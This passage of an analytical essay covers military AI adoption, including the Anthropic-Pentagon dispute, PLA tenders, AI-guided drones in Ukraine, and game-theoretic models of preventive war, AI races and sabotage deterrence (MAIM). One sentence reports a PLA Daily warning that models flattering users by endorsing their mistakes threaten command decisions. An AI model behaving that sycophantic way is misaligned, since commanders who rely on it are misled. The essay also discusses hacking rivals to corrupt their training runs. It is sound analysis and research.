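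### The dispute with Anthropic

A state's forces may also be unable to use a model that one of its own companies built. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in "lethal autonomous warfare". Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. This chronology comes from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

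On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. According to Segal, American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran at about this time. The deadline suggests that officials expected replacing Claude to take months.

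The courts have since ruled partly for each side. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic more widely, for example by telling military contractors to cut unrelated business with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, while the dissenting judge argued that openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling in the separate case remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

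In June the US government took one evening to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but it has more trouble making the company serve American forces on the government's terms. The harm to the military has probably been modest so far, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also make strong models and were willing to supply them. The harm would be much larger if a single company had a long lead over the others and refused.

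### What Chinese tenders show

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its purchasing documents, which are the best public evidence of what it wants from AI. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, have studied two sets of them from 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests. The PLA wanted software to track American ships and submarines, predict political unrest, generate and detect deepfakes, and recommend targets. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

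Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as rapid experimentation in which the PLA expects many projects to fail. But the deadlines are for delivery by the contractor, so they exclude most of the testing, doctrine and training that follow. The requests also don't record whether anyone delivered a working product or whether a unit adopted it.

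For the same two years, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices. The 2,090 that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The number of awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, although the paper gives it as 16%.

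State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties made up 11 of the top 15 contract winners. But companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. An earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020 found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private, so the military was using commercial firms well before today's language models.

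Tenders that mention DeepSeek give a rough idea of how fast a new model reaches the PLA. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By early May, a senior designer of Chinese fighter aircraft had said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. By October, Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, had found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private firms had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers run mainly on Huawei chips.

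The numbers are small and uncertain. The PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen in six months are a tiny fraction of the total. Taiwan News reports that Reuters found only about a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025, and NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* notes that Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau's institute had seen. Actual use could be far higher than the tenders suggest, because a unit can download DeepSeek's weights without a contract and classified purchases never appear on the site. CSET withheld references to the individual requests, which are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check its reading of them.

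Some Chinese military papers make claims about DeepSeek that are hard to believe, so they are better evidence of enthusiasm than of working equipment. One put the model at about an eighth of GPT-4's size and concluded that it could run on drones, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size and the full DeepSeek model needs a server. Experts at a Chinese artillery academy recognised that R1 was too large for small vehicles but, according to Cheung and Lau, recommended V3 as a more compact alternative. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the experts may have meant one of the smaller models trained on R1's answers.

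### The obstacles Chinese officers describe

Chinese officers complain about many of the same things as American ones. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles described a shortage of real data, especially on underwater operations and complex air combat. The writers also worried that officers did not understand AI well enough to question its advice, and that enemies could plant false signals or exploit hidden weaknesses in the software. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found similar worries about data, networks and trustworthy systems in articles from 2020 to 2022, so better models alone evidently do not solve these problems.

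Wang and colleagues at RAND found reports of Chinese units using AI in logistics and training. They found conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions and coordinate groups of autonomous machines, but no evidence of use. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, because an army has good reason to publicise a modern warehouse and hide its targeting software. Probasco and her CSET colleagues are more impressed by China's progress, but they count what the PLA has asked for, while Wang and colleagues looked for signs of use. Both could be right if the PLA buys prototypes quickly but turns few of them into routine equipment.

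Politics may slow the PLA as well. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the official military newspaper. The number of articles insisting that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping's purges had left only two of the seven seats filled on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and Lim argues that AI trained on their reports would learn from the exaggerations.

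That danger applies to software that advises commanders on the state of their own forces, but much less to software that looks for submarines in sonar recordings, since nobody's career depends on what the sonar picked up. Lim's argument is plausible but indirect. PLA Daily discusses fabricated data and AI's need for good data, but Lim found no article that connects the purges to the quality of military AI, and censorship would probably keep such an article out. The newspaper has been more open about a related problem. In June 2026 it warned that models that flatter users by endorsing their mistakes pose a "severe threat" to command decisions, as Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post.

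In terms of adoption capacity, China has the money, and the open question is whether its army is flexible enough.

### Copying and countermeasures in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the only large source of evidence on two armies adopting AI while fighting each other. Much of the competition is about jamming. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio while watching its video, but the link often fails near the target, where the drone flies low and enemy jammers are close. If the pilot locks the drone onto the target while the link still works, a small onboard computer can follow the target in the camera image and steer the drone over the last few hundred metres.

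Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a unit would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Yet only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. The technology was cheap and worked well, but producing and fitting it in quantity still took time. Human pilots still flew most drones in the war as of March 2026, according to Wang and colleagues.

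The two sides have copied each other at very different speeds:

| Innovation | First reported use | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that lock onto a target with machine vision | Ukraine and Russia, autumn 2023 | Almost simultaneous |
| Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block | Russia, spring 2024 | Ukraine, in quantity about a year later |
| Drones that search for and choose targets themselves | Russia's V2U, early 2025 | Ukraine, not yet in mass use in September 2026 |

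The dates are approximate because they come largely from manufacturers, captured wreckage and videos that each army chose to publish. Fibre-optic drones are not AI, but they solve the same problem as machine vision, so the two compete for money and factory space.

The evidence for Russia's lead in autonomous drones comes partly from Ukraine. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks in drones. He named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya, and said that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, presented this as Ukraine's admission that it lagged behind in AI drones, and quoted experts who praised Russia's results. RT obviously wanted Russia to look strong, but Beskrestnov also had a reason to stress the Russian lead, since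 fear of falling behind helps Ukraine's own programme get funding.

Russia built this lead without good AI models of its own. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U's computer was a Chinese product containing an Nvidia module. Such a module can run a small program that recognises vehicles and people. Developers have been able to download these programs for years, so a state does not need a frontier language model to build an autonomous drone.

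An army that fields autonomous weapons has to decide how many mistakes it will accept. Dubow (2026) writes in an opinion article, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, that a Russian drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Either the drone could not tell civilians from soldiers or its users did not care. An army that skips careful testing can field a weapon sooner, which may partly explain Russia's lead. Dubow's claim that the drone was the first of its kind is doubtful. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Libyan government forces had used Turkish drones programmed to attack without a data link in 2020, and the makers of Ukraine's Saker Scout said in 2023 that it had struck targets on its own.

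Countermeasures can end an advantage much faster than copying does. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, had an efficiency of 70% when Ukraine first used it, and that six weeks later Russian jamming had cut that to 6%. If those figures are hit rates, Ukraine went from needing about 1.4 shells per hit to about 17. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI-guided drones. Jamming the radio link does little against a drone that has already locked on, but soldiers can still use nets, smoke, decoys and shotguns.

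The Russian and Ukrainian armies both used AI-powered drones by October 2026, when President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that the incentives to use more autonomous drones will remove humans from targeting completely.

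### Freelancers with a commercial model

Groups far smaller than an army can also use commercial AI for military work. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* reports that the freelancers programmed drones meant to select targets and detonate without human approval. Anthropic's terms forbid this, and the company had lost its Pentagon business over much the same restriction. The terms bound the Pentagon because it had signed them and wanted to use Claude openly, but they could not stop freelancers who were willing to ignore them until somebody noticed.

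The freelancers did not need their own model, a data centre or a state's permission. But besides finished code, a swarm needs aircraft, radios that survive jamming and many test flights. *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones* (Tucker, 2026) reports that AI companies have warned about Russian use of American models for drones and cyberattacks, but that the Trump administration has not acted on the warnings. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

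### Slow armies and fast drones

Much of the disagreement over how long a military lead in AI lasts comes from comparing different kinds of systems. Those who think fielding is so slow that a lead in models matters little for years can point to Maven, which had to connect many commands' data and procedures in a cautious peacetime bureaucracy. Those who think software and cheap hardware spread too fast for anyone to keep a lead can point to the drone war, where a workshop can change one program, try it at the front the same week and lose only a cheap aircraft if it fails.

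Neither view holds in its strong form. Maven added most of its users in little more than two years once the groundwork was done, so a force that has finished that groundwork could benefit from a better model almost at once. In Ukraine, Russia seems to have kept a lead in self-targeting drones for well over a year, even though the parts are commercially available. Armies at war also have a reason to hurry that the PLA now lacks, so its peacetime record is a poor guide to how fast it would field AI in a crisis.

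A few months' lead in frontier models has so far mattered less for command software and drones than data, factories and the willingness to accept mistakes. American and Chinese models are only months apart, but some organisations take years longer than others to field a system, so a state may well lead in models and still have a worse-equipped army.

Hacking is the main exception. A model that can break into a network by itself, as the best ones did in the British tests, needs no factory or aircraft and very little integration with other weapons. An attacker can use it within days of getting it. Even with an equally good model, a defender needs much longer, because it has to find the flaws, test the repairs and install them on thousands of machines without interrupting their work.

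## Strategic theory: how the speed of diffusion affects the risk of war

A state that expects its position to get worse may prefer to fight while its chances are still good, which political scientists call preventive war. AI could give either side this motive, because the leader may fear that its lead will vanish as the technology spreads, and the follower may fear that the lead will become permanent.

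War destroys things that both sides value, so rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

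### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose a leader and a follower divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The leader would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. A war in the first period settles both, and the winner takes everything. War costs the leader c whenever it happens, and the leader values the second period at a fraction d of the first. War now is therefore worth

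p1(1 + d) − c.

If the leader waits, the follower can offer it at most everything in the first period, worth 1. In the second period the follower has grown stronger and offers only what the leader could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2 − c), and the leader prefers war when

d(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + c(1 − d).

The left side is what the leader loses through its decline. The right side is mostly what the follower can hand over now to make up for it. With d = 0.95 and c = 0.2, the results are:

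| Leader's chance of winning, now and later | Value of war now | Value of peace at best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.29 | War |
| 0.8, then 0.7 | 1.36 | 1.48 | Peace |
| 0.6, then 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.29 | Peace |
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.10 | Peace |

In the first row, both sides would be better off with a deal than with war. If the follower gave the leader 0.7 in each period, the leader would get 1.365, slightly more than from war. The follower would get 0.585, far more than the 0.19 it could expect from fighting at the same cost. But in the second period the follower could offer 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the leader would have to accept. The leader attacks because it knows this in advance.

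In this example, the danger arises when a large lead erodes abruptly. A large lead adds to the danger because a follower with little chance of winning a war has little to offer the leader.

Other versions of the model give the same result for abrupt falls but not for small ones. Fearon's version has infinitely many periods, so the follower has only one period in which to compensate the leader for a permanent loss. If q1 and q2 are the follower's chances of winning a war now and later, war follows when d·q2 − q1 exceeds c(1 − d)². With the same numbers, the right side is only 0.0005, and war follows in all four cases in the table.

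Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a less alarming condition. He assumes that war destroys a fraction w of everything at stake, now and in future, and he lets the declining state keep whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Very patient states then go to war over a shift in power of size s only when

s(1 − w) > w.

If war destroys a fifth of everything, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points to cause a war. Both falls of 30 points therefore lead to war, whatever the starting level, and both falls of 10 points end in peace. If war destroys more than half of everything, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't change by more than 100 percentage points. The commitment problem alone should therefore not cause a war between states that can devastate each other, if a later war would be as destructive as one today.

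### What this implies for a lead in AI

Fast diffusion isn't dangerous in these models if it is steady. If a follower always stays six months behind, the balance of power stays roughly the same, so p1 and p2 are nearly equal. The lag in public models has shown no clear trend since 2023, which is somewhat reassuring. The leader's motive for war would come from a sudden change, such as a rival stealing the weights of the leader's best model or finding a much better training method.

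Even if a state lost its lead in AI models quickly, its chance of winning a war would fall more gradually, because armies take months or years to field new systems. The American atomic monopoly was a clearer case of a large lead that ended abruptly, and the United States did not attack.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk war, but that it doesn't explain the war by itself.

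Similar reasoning applies when states bargain over things that are themselves sources of strength. Powell shows that a state can give up such things gradually without war, but that a single concession that shifts power sharply can cause one. Taiwan could be such a concession, because its factories make most of Nvidia's chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race for advanced AI would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

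Hacking may make striking first more advantageous, since attackers can use a new tool faster than defenders can repair their systems. Under Powell's condition, if war destroys a fifth of everything, peace breaks down when striking first instead of second changes a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. He finds no sign that leaders in July 1914 thought the advantage of attacking first made war unavoidable, even though they believed strongly in that advantage. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, by reducing the number of deals that both sides would keep.

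### Uncertainty about a rival's progress

States may also fight because they disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's forces were better than Russia thought. Japan could not announce this, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to work. The same problem is acute for AI-based hacking, because a state that demonstrates a way into a rival's network also shows the rival what to repair.

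*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) changed the theory of preventive war by asking what causes shifts in power. Most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, which takes time to produce results. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before it succeeds, so the state has no reason to invest. Peace therefore holds when investment is fully visible. If a state can hide its investment, it may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and they may attack on suspicion.

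Uncertainty about a rival's secret programme can lead to mistaken wars. Suppose a preventive war would do a state 20 units of harm, and the programme, if it exists, would do it 60. The state should attack once it thinks the chance that the programme exists is above one in three. If its estimates are accurate, up to two-thirds of the wars it starts near that threshold will be against rivals that have no programme.

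Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. David Lake, whose account of the war their article had challenged, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva but called the article an important addition to the theory. Denying a weapons programme doesn't help much. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that Iran calls its nuclear programme peaceful, and would say the same if it were not.

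AI fits this account well. Outsiders can estimate a large data centre's computing power, but they can't see which methods its owner uses or how good its unreleased models are. The same building can serve office workers or train a model for military research. Pruet and colleagues add that an adversary may be unable to observe important discoveries made inside a small data centre. Reports of powerful unreleased American models could therefore worry Beijing more than a published score would, because outsiders don't know how strong those models are.

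### Whether a lead of months could become permanent

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition that also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. Bostrom compared the lead with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project a few months ahead would finish alone if that took days or weeks, but several projects would go through it together if it took many years.

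Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead of months could be militarily decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones, and that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". His argument depends on several assumptions all being true.

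A six-month lead would allow a state to dominate its rivals only if AI progress accelerated sharply. AI-assisted research could cause such an acceleration, but the best available estimates suggest that the feedback between better AI and faster research is still too weak to sustain itself. Without acceleration, a six-month lead stays about as valuable as it is now, which is far from enough for domination.

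The leader would also have to stop its rivals from copying its work. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think spying would make any advantage short-lived. That is plausible for a lead that depends on one set of weights, but less certain during very rapid progress, when a stolen model might be out of date within weeks.

To gain a decisive advantage, the leading state would have to turn better models into military power before its rivals caught up. An AI system might design an excellent missile interceptor in a week, but factories would still have to build thousands of them. People who expect such an advantage think AI will speed up manufacturing too. Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are the most plausible way for a lead of months to matter militarily.

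Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads, roughly China's stockpile by common estimates. A first strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30, and a defence that stopped 90% of those would let three through. If failures were independent, the strike and the defence together would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each warhead to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

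The warheads' chances of surviving an attack might not be independent, because a single flaw in the rival's command network could disable every warhead at once, and AI might be good at finding such flaws. But the leader could not test the attack beforehand, and its own cities would be at risk if the attack failed. Patell and Guest cite Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely.

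Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that a decade of research produces a century's advances. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), American shipyards began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. The navy could not redesign its submarines as quickly as sensors might improve, but it could change its patrols, decoys and other weapons faster than its hulls, and AI would help with those changes too.

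In a 2025 essay, Fearon argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it is no reason to think that a lead of months would be enough to overcome such countermeasures. On present evidence, such a lead could bring a large temporary advantage in hacking, but a permanent advantage over a nuclear power looks unlikely.

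### Why the follower may act anyway

A follower may go to war to stop a leader from gaining a decisive advantage, even if that advantage is impossible, as long as the follower believes in it. Suppose the follower now gets 0.4 of the stakes in each period. If this continued forever, with a discount factor of d = 0.95, it would be worth 8 times the stakes of one period. A war to stop the leader would destroy 80% of everything and give the follower a 40% chance of winning the rest, so it would be worth only 1.6.

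If the follower is certain the leader will take everything from the next period on, waiting is worth 0.4. Even if the leader gave it everything in the present period, waiting would be worth only 1, so the follower prefers this ruinous war. Powell's condition does not protect against war here, because a leader with a decisive advantage could fight later with little loss to itself.

Doubt changes the result a great deal, because the follower prefers war only if it is more than about 84% sure of losing everything. Patell and Guest list three things it might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. A very anxious government that gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together only a 51% chance.

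Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this fear could keep the peace. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by hacking in to corrupt its training runs, then attack its power supply or bomb its data centres. No state would make the attempt, because each would expect this response. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

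The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds, based on what its spies can find out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that detecting a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, poor detection would also lead to attacks on harmless projects.

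It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with little human help. But companies are handing this work to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day on which the recursion begins.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the people in charge already believe in it, and some of them may not. Sabotage against a nuclear-armed state could escalate in ways nobody intended. The paper also predicts that any such arrangement will be temporary, because chips and methods keep improving. If methods improve threefold a year, a project that needs a million chips today will need about 110,000 in two years, and a site of that size is much easier to hide or duplicate.

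Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful task is to make those threats less likely to escalate. Governments could, for instance, agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage and build data centres away from cities.

This reply convincingly predicts that governments will consider sabotage, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do it safely. It does little to solve the problem of detection. Patell and Guest also object that Hendrycks and Khoja treat trust between rivals as impossible without considering how a state might earn it.

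### How a narrow lead affects safety

A lead also affects how carefully its holder works. The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team that is ahead after accounting for this slowdown wins.

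Let L be the leader's advantage, in units where full safety costs 1, and let S be its level of safety. Each team values winning safely at 1 and disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by the other team at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under S − L, which is worth about S − L to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets S(1 − e). The follower therefore cuts its safety and overtakes whenever S is greater than L/e. To stay ahead, the leader can't choose a level of safety above

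S = L/e.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that making an AI completely safe would delay it by a year. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 67% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

The table shows that halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. Its figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows how much delay safety requires.

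Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know how far along everyone is. A leader that sees a rival close behind has less reason to be careful. Debs and Monteiro, by contrast, concluded that war becomes less likely when investments are visible. More openness could therefore make a mistaken attack less likely but an accident more likely, unless the states also agreed to slow down.

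Some recent behaviour doesn't fit the model. Moonshot is behind, yet it accepted lower scores to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. Companies respond to customers, governments and their own staff as well as to rivals. No public data show how their spending on safety changes with the size of their lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the fear of disaster may not restrain a race. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, I the cost of attempting it and D the damage if it fails. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

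V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 102. If the damage D doubles to 200, the threshold rises to 202, so greater destruction makes a strike less attractive. In the race to build human-level AI, D disappears from the formula because a state that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival's AI goes wrong.

That result assumes the rival will go ahead regardless. If one state's restraint makes the other's more likely, waiting does reduce the danger, and D matters again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

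### Keeping the lead, sharing it or agreeing on limits

American politicians mostly want to keep the lead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Segal expects the United States to stay ahead if it maintains good relations with its AI companies and doesn't hold back innovation. The racing model gives some support for keeping the lead, since a longer lead leaves more time to work on safety. But this helps only if the leader uses the time for safety, and a longer lead also gives the follower more reason to fear that the lead will become permanent.

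Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep its lead and promise not to use it to threaten other states' survival. In the worked example, the stronger follower gained 0.4 by offering 0.3 instead of 0.7, so the other side should believe its promise only if it would lose more than 0.4 by breaking it. A state with a decisive advantage might gain far more, so the ordinary embarrassment of breaking a treaty would not be enough. The government making the promise may also be out of office by the time it matters.

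They therefore look for ways to make the harmful action difficult as well as embarrassing. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its model's behaviour, or hardware could block certain capabilities. Rivals would have to be able to check these measures, and the more ambitious ones depend on technology that doesn't exist. Patell and Guest accept that no available measure would reassure an adversary that was certain of the worst, but the earlier calculation suggests that a less certain one may need only modest reassurance.

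Fearon notes that a rising state may also avoid an attack by giving up some of its new power, and that great powers used to allow one another compensating gains of territory for this reason. In the worked example, the follower could prevent war by limiting its gains so that the leader's chance of winning fell to 0.58 instead of 0.5.

Sharing AI is harder because its effects depend on what is shared. Access to an American model would do little to reassure China, since Washington could withdraw that access. Giving China a copy of the weights would be much more credible, but thieves or terrorists might eventually get them too. Sharing also shortens the lead, which in the racing model makes everyone less careful unless hostility falls at the same time.

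Rendall and colleagues prefer limits and cooperation. They argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the competition it was supposed to win. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers and arms-control specialists measure the dangers together, and that governments set up reliable communication channels before they deploy autonomous weapons. These are sensible first steps even for states that intend to keep competing.

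A limit on capabilities would need much stronger verification. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can judge an algorithm, so a limit on computing power is the natural place to start. But if methods improve threefold a year, the permitted computing power would have to fall by two-thirds every year to hold capabilities constant. Governments would also have to trust that no secret improvement in methods had made the limit ineffective.

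The choice between these policies depends heavily on whether AI's military value arrives gradually or in a jump. Pruet and colleagues describe a follower deciding whether to attack the leader's AI programme. The follower loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits come gradually, but attacking may look better if they come abruptly and bring decisive advantage. They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary in the rest, and the hacking results of 2026 look most like this pattern.

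For spiky AI, the leader's best policy is probably to keep a modest lead, use some of it to test models and repair vulnerable systems before releasing the models, and tell rivals enough about its largest projects to make a surprise less likely. This wouldn't be enough if a jump to superintelligence were close, and we can't tell from theory whether one is. The strategic models also don't explain how a frightened government estimates its chances. In the example above, the difference between 50% and 84% determines whether there is war, and no intelligence agency can measure a rival's intentions that precisely.
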